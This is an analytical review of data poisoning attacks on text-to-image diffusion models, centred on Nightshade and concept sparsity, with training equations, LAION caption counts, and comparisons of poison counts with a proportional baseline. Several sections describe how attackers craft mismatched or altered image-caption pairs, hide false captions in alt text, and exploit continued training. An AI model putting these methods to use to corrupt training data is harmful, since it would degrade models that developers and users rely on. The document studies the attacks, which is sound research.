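# Concept sparsity and prompt-specific poisoning of text-to-image diffusion models

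## How image generators learn from captions and how poisoning works

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E, turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers train these models on pairs of images and captions, mostly gathered from the web, and a single training set may hold 500 million to 5 billion pairs. Data poisoning means planting misleading material in a training set so that the resulting model misbehaves. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argued in *Nightshade* that someone who wants to spoil a model's drawings of dogs has to contend only with the part of the training set that teaches the model what "dog" means. They call the smallness of that part concept sparsity, where a concept is a word or short phrase that names an object or a style, such as "dog" or "cubism". Many people had assumed that the size of the whole training set protected image generators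 from poisoning, since one percent of 500 million pairs is five million images.

Whether the argument works depends on how captions enter training in the first place.

### Learning to predict noise

Most of the models at issue are latent diffusion models, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced to cut the cost of training. An encoder network first compresses an image $x$ into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$. At a reduction factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. The training program then draws some random noise $\epsilon$ and a random noise level $t$, and mixes noise and latent:

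$$z_t = a_t z + b_t \epsilon$$

As $t$ rises, $a_t$ shrinks and $b_t$ grows, until almost nothing of the picture remains. Meanwhile a text encoder $\tau$ converts the caption $y$ into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. The denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy latent, the noise level and the encoded caption, and must output the noise that went in. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to keep the squared error small on average:

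$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

The version without captions comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). To make a new picture, the user's machine starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little of the predicted noise each time. A decoder then turns the resulting latent into pixels.

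The model learns to use the word "dog" only because it helps predict the noise, since nothing in this loss defines a dog. Many different images could lie beneath heavy noise, and the caption "a dog on a beach" narrows them down. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average noise over all the training pairs that fit both the noisy latent and the caption. The model therefore learns to associate "dog" with whatever the images captioned "dog" tend to show. The loss doesn't check whether captions are true, so a cat image captioned "dog" counts toward that average in the same way as a correctly captioned image.

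A network that fitted its training pairs perfectly would draw cats for "dog" only as often as cats occur among the images captioned "dog". If one in ten of those images were poisoned, one drawing in ten would be wrong. To spoil nearly every drawing, an attacker would need several times as many poisoned pairs as clean, untampered ones. If attacks have reportedly succeeded with much less poison, real training must differ from this ideal in some way. Perhaps the training run is short, the poison arrives late, or each poisoned image changes the model more than an ordinary one does.

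Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* that developers normally keep the image encoder and the text encoder fixed while they train the rest of the system. Poisoning therefore changes only how the denoising network uses the encoding of the word "dog", not the encoding itself. An attacker can also study a fixed encoder in advance if its developers have published it. All the Stable Diffusion 1.x models share one.

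### Where words attach to parts of the picture

The caption reaches the picture through layers that use cross-attention. At each location in the image grid, the network computes a vector called a query from the noisy latent. From each encoded word it computes two more, a key and a value. The match between a location's query and a word's key sets how much of that word's value flows into that location. Rombach and colleagues write this as

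$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \quad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\; K = W_K\,\tau(y),\; V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

where $\varphi(z_t)$ is the network's internal representation of the noisy latent, $d$ is the length of the vectors, and training sets the three matrices $W$. The softmax turns the matching scores at each location into weights that sum to one.

In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested whether these weights show where in the image a word is depicted, using Stable Diffusion 2.0. They added up the weights for each noun over all layers and denoising steps, kept the strongest region, and compared it with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in 200 generated images. The overlap, measured as shared area divided by combined area, was roughly 58 to 65 percent at their best setting, compared with about 20 percent for marking the whole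 image.

Ding and colleagues examined the same kind of map after poisoning. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on 20,000 pairs, 200 of which tied the word "bird" to the visual features of a chandelier. For the prompt "a photo of bird", the map for "bird" highlighted a chandelier. In a comparison model where they had poisoned "fish" instead, the map still outlined a bird. These results fit the idea that a small amount of poison changes what the model associates with one word without affecting other words, though a few example pictures are weak evidence.

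Newer models combine text and image differently and are trained to predict a different target. According to *TIDE* (2026), most leading systems now follow Stable Diffusion 3. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes that model, which puts text and image into one sequence and lets every element attend to every other. The model also learns to predict the difference between noise and image, not the noise alone. Esser and colleagues show that the new loss equals the old one with different weights on the noise levels, and that such weights do not change the optimum, so the earlier point about averages still holds.

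*Seg4Diff* (2025) identifies particular layers of Stable Diffusion 3 that still tie words to coherent regions of the image. Blurring the attention in those layers made the images stop matching their prompts. So newer models also have layers where a false association between a word and an image could form. However, the Nightshade experiments used older designs, and their figures may not hold for newer ones.

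### Training from scratch and continued training

Training a large model from scratch is expensive. Shan and colleagues put the training of the first version of Stable Diffusion at 150,000 hours of processor time, or about $600,000. So developers often take an existing model and update it on a new, much smaller dataset, which is called continued training. They made Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 this way, each from an earlier version.

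The amount of clean data that counteracts the poison depends on how the model is trained. When a developer trains a model from scratch, every clean image-caption pair about dogs counteracts the poison in the same run. When a developer continues training an existing model, the old clean pairs have already shaped the weights but are not used again, so only the clean pairs in the new data counteract the poison during training.

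Shan and colleagues tested poisoning both in a model trained from scratch and in finished models that were updated with new data. They trained the first model on a million pairs, which took eight days on a single high-end processor. On average, 2,260 clean pairs related to each concept they attacked. They also updated three finished models (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd) on 100,000 new pairs each. Those models had already learned each concept from about 986,000 clean pairs on average, but this protects them less than it might seem to, because poisoned images make up a larger share of an update than of a full training set. A hundred poisoned images would be one in a thousand pairs in the update, compared with one in six million in a full training set of 600 million. If "dog" appears in about 0.1 percent of captions, as it does in one large web collection that the team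 measured, the new data contain only around a hundred clean captions that mention dogs.

A small number of poisoned samples may be enough to corrupt a model during continued training, but the same number may not be enough against a large model trained from scratch. The Nightshade team did not test this at full scale because of the cost.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker picks a poisoned concept, such as "dog", and usually a destination concept, such as "cat", that the model should draw instead. Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker can add a small number of image-caption pairs to the training set, edit both the image and the caption, and use a public image model to prepare them. The attacker cannot change the training code, the rest of the data or the finished model. Anyone with a website roughly fits this description. Ding and colleagues make largely the same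 assumptions.

The simplest poison is an ordinary photograph of a cat with a caption about a dog. An attacker can put the false caption in the image's alt text, which browsers display only when the image fails to load, so visitors rarely notice it. Nightshade instead keeps the caption accurate and alters the image slightly, so that the model's encoder represents it as something else.

An outside attacker does not know which sites a developer will scrape, or when, and much of the poison will never reach a training set. The attacker also cannot change a collection that a developer has already downloaded. The poison counts in the literature include only pairs that were used in training, so an attacker would have to publish more than that, possibly far more.

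A backdoored model works normally until a prompt contains a secret trigger phrase, and then it produces an image the attacker chose. Prompt-specific poisoning needs no trigger and makes an ordinary word, such as "dog", fail for every user who types it. The damage is easier to discover than a backdoor, since a developer can ask for a dog and look at the result. The attack is also harder to carry out, because "dog" has a great deal of clean data behind it and a strange trigger phrase has hardly any, which is why concept sparsity matters so much here.

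Many backdoor attacks also assume privileged access. Shan and colleagues cite some that modify the denoising process or the training loss, and one that had to poison half the dataset. But Ding and colleagues mention a later backdoor that uses long descriptive prompts as triggers and works without changing the training process. The trigger, rather than the access required, therefore distinguishes backdoor attacks from poisoning attacks.

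Artists use Glaze and Mist to protect their personal styles from someone who fine-tunes a private copy of a model on 10 or 20 images by one artist. This protection is designed for cases where most of those images carry it. Poison aimed at a general model, by contrast, will always be a tiny minority of the training data.

### Who might do it

Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a tool for artists and other image owners. Scrapers can ignore opt-out lists and do-not-crawl notices, and Nightshade's poisoned images are meant to give them a reason to comply. The team released Nightshade as an application and counted 250,000 downloads in the first five days.

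Poisoning could have commercial uses. In *Meet Nightshade*, Keegan asked Shawn Shan about making a prompt for "luxury cars" produce Teslas, and about a film studio making its characters' names produce generic substitutes. Shan acknowledged that there might be collateral damage but thought the tool was worth it because artists now have so little power. A company could also try to make a competitor's image generator look broken, and vandals could poison one for no reason.

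People who poison images have different goals, which affects what counts as failure. Shan told Keegan that if a developer detects and discards the poisoned images, the artist has "in some sense" also won, because the developer no longer trains on the artist's work. A vandal gains nothing if the images are discarded.

### Three measures of damage

Two of the usual measures rely on CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the web in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. For each batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity between the encodings of the $N$ true matches and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ false ones. As a result, the encodings of dog pictures are close to that of the text "dog". CLIP can then classify an image by picking the candidate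 name whose encoding is closest to the image's.

Shan and colleagues measure attack success rate as the share of a poisoned model's images that CLIP assigns to something other than the concept in the prompt. They prompt the model with phrases like "a photo of" followed by the concept, generate 1,000 images, and use CLIP to classify each one as one of 91 objects or 30 styles. Any wrong label counts, even if it isn't the destination concept. Even unpoisoned models score up to 8 percent. CLIP can make mistakes, and the team also had 185 people rate images.

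The **CLIP alignment score** is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of an image and its prompt, averaged over many prompts. *CLIPScore* (2021) multiplies the cosine by 2.5 and sets negative values to zero, but the figures in the Nightshade paper appear to be plain cosines. Clean Stable Diffusion XL scores 0.33 and a model that outputs only random noise scores 0.20, so a drop of a few hundredths is large.

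**FID.** The Fréchet inception distance, from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image classifier called Inception turns every picture into a vector of features. With mean $m$ and covariance $C$ for the generated set, and $m_w$ and $C_w$ for the real one,

$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(C + C_w - 2(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

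A lower Fréchet inception distance (FID) is better. Heusel and colleagues found that FID rises steadily as one adds noise, blur or unrelated images. FID ignores prompts, so a model that produced flawless cats for the prompt "dog" would score barely worse. Shan and colleagues therefore use FID and the alignment score, over 20,000 everyday prompts, to detect damage to a model as a whole. They report an FID of 15.0 for clean Stable Diffusion XL and 49.4 for pure noise. FID values are hard to compare between papers. Heusel and colleagues, for example, show recognizable images from stages of a face generator with FIDs of 100 or more.

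### The argument in five premises

The claim that a small attacker can spoil a large model rests on five premises.

1. **Few images teach each concept.** As a share of the training set this looks safe even for a common word. As a count it is less comfortable, since 0.1 percent of 600 million is still 600,000 pictures.
2. **An attacker need only outweigh those images.** Pictures of teapots do nothing to defend "dog". Pictures of puppies and wolves may well do so, and the attacker has to outweigh them too.
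3. **Crafted poisons weigh more per image than clean ones.** Ordinary pictures of dogs differ in so many ways that their effects on the weights partly cancel. An attacker can choose images that all push in one direction.
4. **The poisons survive the data pipeline.** Developers discard pairs whose caption does not fit the image, and some replace web captions with machine-written ones.
5. **The number needed stays within reach as training sets grow.** If the required poison rises in step with the clean images of a concept, growth makes the attack steadily more expensive. If it hardly rises, growth protects nobody.

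Common words are vulnerable because each crafted poison image influences the model more than a clean image does. Without that extra influence, an attack on an obscure painting style might still succeed through the number of poison images alone, but an attack on "dog" in a model trained from scratch would need hundreds of thousands of them. An experiment that mixes poison directly into the training data can show this greater influence, but only a test with real filters and captioning software can show that the poison would reach the training data.

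## Concept sparsity: how many images teach each concept

How many images teach a model the word "dog" depends on what one counts. One could count images with captions that contain "dog", images with captions that contain "dog" or a related word such as "puppy", or images that show a dog regardless of the caption. Shan and colleagues use the first two methods.

### Word frequency and semantic frequency

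Word frequency is the share of training captions that contain the concept's word. For a training set of $n$ pairs with captions $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the word frequency of a concept $C$ is

$$f_{\text{word}}(C) = \frac{|\{i : C \in y_i\}|}{n}$$

Semantic frequency also counts captions that contain a word close to $C$ in meaning. To decide what is close, Shan and colleagues pass each word through CLIP's text encoder $\tau$ and measure the straight-line distance between the resulting vectors. Two words are related if that distance is below 4.8:

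$$f_{\text{sem}}(C) = \frac{|\{i : \text{some } C' \in y_i \text{ has } \lVert \tau(C') - \tau(C) \rVert_2 < 4.8\}|}{n}$$

A word is at distance zero from itself, so semantic frequency cannot be lower than word frequency. The team chose a radius of 4.8 after measuring the distances between known synonyms. That value applies only to this encoder, since another would space the same words differently. When the team later sorted 2,000 concepts by their distance from a poisoned concept in Stable Diffusion XL, an average of five others lay within 3.0 and 13 more between 3.0 and 6.0. If the distances are on the same scale, a radius of 4.8 would cover between five and 18 other words.

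### What LAION-Aesthetic contains

The team measured both frequencies in LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million image-caption pairs that is often used to train image generators. Its captions contain 22,833 valid English words, and the team treated every noun among them as a concept. Over 92 percent of the nouns each appear in fewer than 0.04 percent of the captions, or 240,000 captions. When related words are included, over 92 percent still fall below 0.2 percent, and the highest semantic frequency of any common noun is 4.17 percent.

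Shan and colleagues also looked up ten words sampled from those people use most in Midjourney prompts, because obscure nouns that nobody types into an image generator could account for much of this sparsity. The ten words had an average word frequency of 0.07 percent, and six were at 0.04 percent or below. The table lists seven of them, with their frequencies converted into numbers of captions.

| Concept | Word frequency | Captions | Semantic frequency | Captions |
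|---|---|---|---|---|
| night | 0.22% | 1,320,000 | 1.69% | 10,140,000 |
| portrait | 0.17% | 1,020,000 | 3.28% | 19,680,000 |
| dragon | 0.049% | 294,000 | 0.104% | 624,000 |
| fantasy | 0.040% | 240,000 | 0.047% | 282,000 |
| anime | 0.027% | 162,000 | 0.036% | 216,000 |
| neon | 0.024% | 144,000 | 0.93% | 5,580,000 |
| alien | 0.0087% | 52,000 | 0.012% | 72,000 |

Including related words raises the count much more for some concepts than for others. It adds less than a fifth to the count for "fantasy" but multiplies the count for "neon" by almost 40.

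### A small share and a small count

Even "alien", the rarest of the ten words, appears in about 52,000 captions. Yet Shan and colleagues write in their abstract that the number of training images for a concept is generally "on the order of thousands". A word appears in fewer than 10,000 LAION-Aesthetic captions only if its frequency is below 0.0017 percent, about a fifth of the figure for "alien". Popular prompt words are more common than that, though many obscure nouns may not be.

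The phrase fits the team's small from-scratch model, which was trained on an average of 2,260 related clean images per concept, but not the pretrained models, where the average of 986,000 is more than 400 times as high. As shares of the training set, the two averages are close, at 0.23 percent of one million and about 0.16 percent of 600 million. So the number of images per concept grows roughly in proportion to the training set.

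An attacker has to make and publish every poisoned image, so a small attacker can spoil a large model only if the attack needs few images. When a concept appears in a small share of the training set, the attacker can ignore most of the set but may still need many images. Matching the clean captions for "fantasy" one for one, for example, would take 240,000 images, far more than an artist with a website could supply.

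If a model's training were continued with an update of 100,000 image-caption pairs with the same word frequencies, about 40 captions would mention "fantasy" and nine would mention "alien". Sparsity therefore helps an attacker much more against such an update than against a large model trained from scratch, where the same share of captions is a much larger number.

### Long tails in other collections

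Other training sets are uneven too, like LAION-Aesthetic. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) compiled 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets and searched for them in five collections of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs. In each collection, a few concepts were very common, and over two thirds had almost negligible frequencies relative to the collection's size. Concept frequencies were also correlated across the four collections they compared (0.63 to 0.97), even though different teams had gathered and cleaned the data in different ways. This is probably because all the collections came from the web. A developer who scrapes a new training set can expect roughly the same concepts to be scarce.

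Newer training sets have the same skew but larger counts. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) sorted its data into about 285,000 fine-grained categories. Roughly 2 percent of the categories had more than ten million occurrences each, and together they accounted for over 30 percent of all occurrences. About half of the categories had fewer than 100,000 each.

These developers then rebalanced the data by keeping every image in categories with fewer than 100,000 and thinning out the larger categories. This raises the rare concepts' share of the data without adding any images of them, and it removes clean images of the common concepts. If clean images protect a concept, rebalancing leaves "dog" somewhat less protected than the raw totals suggest.

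Caption counts also include repeats. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that 5.82 percent of the pairs in a sample of LAION-400M had captions that occurred more than once. "Patent Drawing" appeared 10,027 times and "Throw Pillow" 3,246 times. This hardly matters for most words, but a word that occurs mainly in product listings may have less varied data than its frequency implies.

### How many images a model needs

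Whether 52,000 images of aliens is a lot depends on how many a model needs to learn what an alien looks like. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) estimated this number for faces and artists' styles in *How Many Images Does It Take?*. They call it the imitation threshold, the number of training images at which a model starts to produce a recognizable likeness.

Verma and colleagues used existing models, because the direct method, training many models on different numbers of images of the same person, would cost millions of dollars. They assembled four sets of 400 names each (celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists) and estimated how many training images showed each person or style. They then generated 1,000 images of each with the models and scored the likeness with networks built to compare faces or styles. When they sorted the names by image count, the scores stayed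 low at first and then jumped. They located the jump with an algorithm that detects changes in a sequence.

Across four models, the thresholds ranged from 284 to 626 images for faces and from 208 to 416 for styles. They did not grow in proportion to the training set. For celebrities, the threshold was 626 in a model trained on 400 million pairs and 617 in one trained on 5.85 billion. The two models also differ in other ways, including their text encoders, so this isn't a clean test of dataset size. Still, 617 images were enough in the larger set, where they made up about one in nine million pairs. What a model can learn about a name seems to depend far more on the number of images than on their share of the training set.

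The method assumes that every image of a person is equally useful for learning and that one celebrity is about as easy to learn as another. As a check, the team trained a finished model further on concepts it had never seen, and it needed about 250 images of each. Human ratings of the generated faces agreed with the threshold in 82.5 percent of cases. The exact figures depend on the method, so the result supports only a rough estimate of a few hundred images. In the first version of the study, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), the threshold for classical artists in Stable Diffusion 1.1 was 112 images, compared with 304 in the final version.

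So a few hundred images can teach a model what to draw for a name it didn't know. This makes it more believable that a few hundred poisoned images could change what a word means to a model. But an unknown name is easier to teach because it has no clean images to counteract the new ones, whereas "dog" has hundreds of thousands. The threshold also suggests that the very rarest concepts are poor targets. A model that has seen only 50 paintings by an artist can't imitate that artist anyway, so there is no imitation for an attacker to disrupt.

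Beyond the threshold, more images continue to help, but each one helps less. Udandarao and colleagues found that performance on a concept rises with the logarithm of the number of training images, roughly

$$P \approx a + b \log n$$

Going from 1,000 images to 10,000 therefore improves a model about as much as going from 100,000 to a million. The pattern appeared in ten CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models. It also held when the team took a CLIP training set of 200 million pairs and removed the 50 million most similar to the test data. For the image generators, the team's main plots use a score for how attractive a picture looks, which doesn't measure whether it shows the right thing. The team reports similar trends for CLIP scores and human ratings.

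The curve describes how well a model performs on a concept, so it doesn't show whether the last 900,000 clean images of dogs protect against poisoning. Even if those images barely improved the model's performance, each one could still have made its learned concept of a dog harder to overturn.

The relationship also holds only on average, with many exceptions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FailureAtlas*, prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 758 general nouns and found that for 162 of them, more than a fifth of the images were wrong. The failing nouns tended to be rarer in a sample of a million training pairs. But "badminton" and "sensor" failed although they were fairly common, and Chen and colleagues caution that adding data would not necessarily fix such failures. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) reports that models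 that match images with text also perform poorly on some frequent classes.

### Concepts that are hard to count

Word frequency best indicates how many images teach a concept when one word names one kind of thing and people who post pictures of it tend to use that word, as with "giraffe". Many concepts don't meet both conditions.

"Person" is among the concepts that Shan and colleagues attacked. According to *MONET* (2026), which describes an open training set, the developers of the image generator Qwen-Image put people at 12.9 percent of their data. No common noun in LAION-Aesthetic comes near that share, even with its neighbors included. The collections differ, but captions probably explain part of the gap, since they often use a name instead of a general word. Verma and colleagues estimate that the English part of LAION-5B has about 362,000 images of Donald Trump and 221,000 of Kate Middleton,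 and few of those captions are likely to include "person". The word could therefore be fairly sparse even in a dataset with many images of people. It may not be sparse in Conceptual Captions, the source of the million pairs for the from-scratch model, because captions there contain only common nouns, so a photograph of a celebrity has to be captioned with a word such as "actor" or "person".

Artists' names pose the opposite problem, because a count of dictionary nouns leaves most of them out. Verma and colleagues searched for full names and found about 96,000 images for Claude Monet but only 19 for the painter Gustav Adolf Mossa. Captions that say just "Mossa" added 15,850. The actress Thandiwe Newton had 172 images, below the threshold, yet the model drew her well. Most captions use an earlier spelling, Thandie Newton, which accounts for another 12,177 images, and the text encoder represents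 the two spellings almost identically. Semantic frequency would merge them, which is a good argument for using it. Conceptual Captions contains no proper nouns, so the from-scratch model was trained on no captions that named an artist, which affects how to interpret any result about artists' names in that model.

Counting captions can also overestimate how many images show a person or an artist's style. On average, only 60 percent of the images whose captions named a person or an artist showed that person or that artist's style. Some of the images that did were still of little help to the model in learning the concept. Of 706 images of the television personality Cacee Cobb, only six showed her alone, and the model drew her badly even though her count was above the threshold.

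It is harder to tell which images teach a style. Semantic frequency adds little to the count for "fantasy", because few words lie close to it in CLIP's text encoder. Shan and colleagues point out that the encoder places "dragon" and "fantasy art" far apart, although the two are related in many contexts. A painting of a dragon may well teach a model something about fantasy art, but it counts toward "fantasy" only if its caption contains that word or a near synonym. The measure compares words and ignores similarities between images, so it probably understates the amount of clean data that teaches a style.

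A compound such as "sports car" can't appear in more captions than the rarer of its two words. Udandarao and colleagues look for captions that contain all the words of a phrase in any position, so a caption about a car park at a sports ground would count. A search for the exact phrase would exclude that caption but miss one that says only "Ferrari". The phrase looks sparse either way. But the encoder probably places "sports car" near "car". If so, most car images also help teach the phrase, and it is much less exposed to poisoning than its own frequency suggests.

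Some combinations of concepts are rare, and a model may struggle with them even when each concept is common on its own. Chen and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 struggled with a sitting zebra and with a dusty chopstick. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) reports that models combine two concepts more reliably when those concepts appear more often in the training data.

The gap between the two kinds of count is clearest for things that pictures show but captions omit, such as floors, sleeves and skies. Udandarao and colleagues ran image-tagging software over the pictures and compared its tags with the captions. The picture and caption shared none of the studied concepts in 5 to 36 percent of pairs, depending on the collection, with 14 percent for LAION-Aesthetic.

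For poisoning, it is better to measure sparsity by counting the captions that mention a concept than the images that show it. The attack changes what a word stands for, and a picture of a floor without "floor" in its caption does little to protect that word from the attack, although it helps the model learn to draw floors. An object can therefore appear in a tenth of all pictures and still be a sparse concept. A developer can also change a concept's sparsity by rewriting captions, without adding or removing any images.

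### Sparser concepts are easier to attack

Shan and colleagues tested whether these frequencies predict vulnerability. They picked 15 objects with different frequencies and attacked each with mismatched-caption poison, meaning ordinary pictures with false captions. In the model trained from scratch, the attack succeeded more often against the sparser objects. Its success correlated strongly with semantic frequency but only weakly with word frequency.

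Fifteen objects are a small sample, and rare objects may differ from common ones in other ways that affect the attack, such as how varied they look. But the team set the 4.8 cutoff from distances between synonyms, not from attack results, so they didn't tune semantic frequency to fit those results. The finding also makes sense because a model that represents "puppy" and "dog" as nearly the same input will learn about one from pictures of the other. In a separate experiment, adding clean images of related concepts made the attack harder, as one would expect if those images protect the word.

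"Neon" and "anime" have about the same word frequency, but the semantic frequency of "neon" is about 26 times as high. If the result for the 15 objects carries over to words like these, "anime" is much easier to poison, and a developer who checked only word frequency would miss the difference.

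## Poisons made of mismatched images and captions

Shan and colleagues poisoned those 15 objects with mismatched images and captions, such as a picture of a cat captioned as a dog. A filter that compares captions with images catches most of these pairs, and software that writes new captions from the images would describe the cats as cats. In the main experiments, the poisoned pairs went into the training data without being filtered or recaptioned.

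### The test on 121 concepts

The team attacked 91 everyday objects and 30 art styles. The training set for the from-scratch model had an average of 2,260 clean images per concept. With 500 poisoned pairs, only 0.05 percent of the training set, the attack's success rate was 77 percent as measured by CLIP. With 1,000 pairs, that rate rose to 92 percent.

Human raters found a higher failure rate than CLIP did, at 82 percent with 500 poisoned pairs and 98 percent with 1,000. Each rater saw 20 images and rated how accurately the prompt described each one, on a five-point scale. The team counted the two lowest scores as failures. CLIP only picks the best label from a list, so it may still choose "dog" for a deformed animal that a person would reject.

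The finished models needed somewhat more poison. In continued training of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, 750 poisoned pairs gave a success rate of about 85 percent, and 1,000 gave more than 90 percent. Sample images from Stable Diffusion XL show four attacks: "dog" to cat, "car" to cow, "cubism" to cartoon and "sports car" to Tesla. The images changed little with 500 poisoned pairs, but the change was obvious with 1,000.

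In all four models, the attack worked better on styles than on objects. Shan and colleagues think this is because a style affects the whole image, while an object occupies only part of it. Another possible reason is that styles have less clean data, since captions probably mention cubism much less often than dogs. The team's list of styles also includes cubism, analytical cubism and synthetic cubism, which CLIP could confuse more easily than a dog and a car.

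### A proportional baseline

For a model that fits its training data perfectly, the predicted share of wrong images is the concept share, meaning the poisoned pairs as a fraction of all the pairs that concern the concept. With $p$ poisoned pairs and $c$ clean ones, that is

$$q = \frac{p}{p + c}$$

This simplified calculation gives every pair the same influence and assumes that the model never fails for any other reason. The table compares its predictions with the CLIP results. For continued training, the table gives two predictions, one that includes the clean images from the original training and one that uses only the clean images of a concept like "dog" in the update.

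| Training | Poisoned pairs | Clean images counted | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 500 | 2,260 | 18% | 77% |
| From scratch | 1,000 | 2,260 | 31% | 92% |
| Continued, original data | 750 | 986,000 | 0.08% | about 85% |
| Continued, original data | 1,000 | 986,000 | 0.1% | over 90% |
| Continued, update only | 750 | 50 to 100 | 88–94% | about 85% |
| Continued, update only | 1,000 | 50 to 100 | 91–95% | over 90% |

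If the baseline were right for the from-scratch model, the attacker would have needed about 7,600 poisoned pairs to reach 77 percent and about 26,000 to reach 92 percent.

### Few clean images in an update

For continued training, the prediction of 0.1 percent is so far off because it counts the 986,000 clean images from the original training, which were not used in the update. Shan and colleagues give the size of the update as 100,000 pairs in the main text of their paper and 50,000 in the appendix, so it contained roughly 50 to 100 clean pictures of dogs. A thousand poisoned pairs outnumbered them by at least ten to one, so during the update a caption about a dog nearly always came with a picture of a cat.

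The formula's predictions come close to the observed rates when it counts only the images in the update. But the original training still offered some protection. With 500 poisoned pairs, the same calculation predicts that 83 to 91 percent of generated images will be wrong, yet the sample images from Stable Diffusion XL had barely changed. A few hundred more poisoned pairs were enough to overcome this protection.

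The experiment therefore shows that an update can overwrite what a model learned from 986,000 clean images if the new data contain hardly any clean images of the concept. It doesn't show that 1,000 poisoned pairs can outweigh 986,000 clean ones in the same training run. If a developer mixed several thousand older pictures of dogs into the update, poisoned pairs would make up a much smaller share of the data for that concept.

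### Why a minority of poisons can win

The from-scratch model trained on the clean and poisoned pairs in the same run. The 500 poisoned pairs made up less than a fifth of the images for an average concept, yet most of the generated images were wrong.

Part of the gap may come from using an average. Suppose half of the concepts had 100 clean images each and the other half had 4,420. The average would still be 2,260, but the baseline would predict failure rates of 83 percent for the rare concepts and 10 percent for the common ones, or 47 percent overall. That is closer to 77 percent than the original prediction of 18 percent. With 1,000 poisoned pairs, the same example gives 55 percent, still well short of 92 percent. We can't tell from the published average how uneven the real counts were, but a more uneven split would close more of the gap.

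The success measure also counts any failure, whereas the baseline counts only images of the destination concept. Adding the failure rate of clean models, up to 8 percent, raises the prediction for 500 poisoned pairs from 18 percent to about 25 percent. To explain the rest of the measured success rate, the poison would have to spoil many images without turning them into the destination concept, for example by making the model's dogs hard to recognize.

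It is also unclear which clean captions to count. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) examines whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the gender imbalance of occupations in its training data. The model appeared to amplify the imbalance by 12.57 percent, but part of the effect came from differences between the training captions and the prompts. Such differences could also matter for poisoning. The test prompts were short, such as "a photo of a dog", and a long caption that mentions a dog in passing may have little effect on how the model responds to them. If so, fewer than 2,260 clean images counteracted the poison.

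Shan and colleagues emphasize a different explanation, that the poisoned pairs are more consistent than the clean ones and so have more influence each. If each poisoned pair counted as much as $w$ clean ones, the baseline would become

$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + c}$$

The result for 500 poisoned pairs then requires a $w$ of about 15, and the result for 1,000 requires about 26. If each poisoned pair had a fixed extra weight, doubling the poison would double the odds of a wrong image, but the odds rose by a factor of about 3.4. These are averages over many concepts, so the exact values mean little, but they suggest that consistency isn't the whole explanation.

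An experiment with a different kind of poison gives some support to the idea that consistency matters. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, trained Stable Diffusion on pictures from ten classes. They added the same visible mark to pictures from the nine classes other than garbage trucks and captioned them all "garbage truck". These poisoned pairs made up 10 percent of the training set. If the classes were about equally large, roughly half of the pictures captioned "garbage truck" showed something else.

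Of 1,000 images that the poisoned model generated for "garbage truck", 54.5 percent showed something else, hardly more than the baseline prediction. But 73.4 percent contained the mark. Garbage trucks with the mark made up 19.4 percent of all the images, although no real garbage truck in the training data had it. The poisoned pictures had little in common except the mark, and it appeared more often than would be expected from its share of the data. In the attack on "dog", all the poisoned pictures show cats, so the cat is the consistent feature.

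### The effect of guidance

Image generators also exaggerate the influence of the prompt when they produce an image. In a technique called classifier-free guidance, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, written $\emptyset$. The program then moves the prediction further in the direction that the prompt suggests:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \emptyset) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \emptyset)\big]$$

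A guidance scale $s$ above 1 makes images fit the prompt better but vary less. If cats and dogs are equally common in the training set as a whole, guidance roughly raises the odds of a cat for the prompt "dog" to the power $s$, which makes the more likely animal even more likely. At a scale of 2, odds of three to one in favor of cats become nine to one. But a model that draws cats 18 percent of the time without guidance would draw them only about 5 percent of the time with it.

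Guidance alone therefore can't explain how a minority of poisoned pairs can outweigh the clean ones. But once they do for some other reason, such as their consistency, guidance could explain why the attack's success rises so steeply.

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, found effects of this kind without any poison. They trained small models on handwritten digits, most of which had a background color specific to the digit. With weak guidance and few denoising steps, the usual color appeared less often in the generated images than in the training data, and with strong guidance, more often. In the same Stable Diffusion model, the share of lawyer portraits showing the more common gender ranged from 94.9 to 98.7 percent depending on the number of steps.

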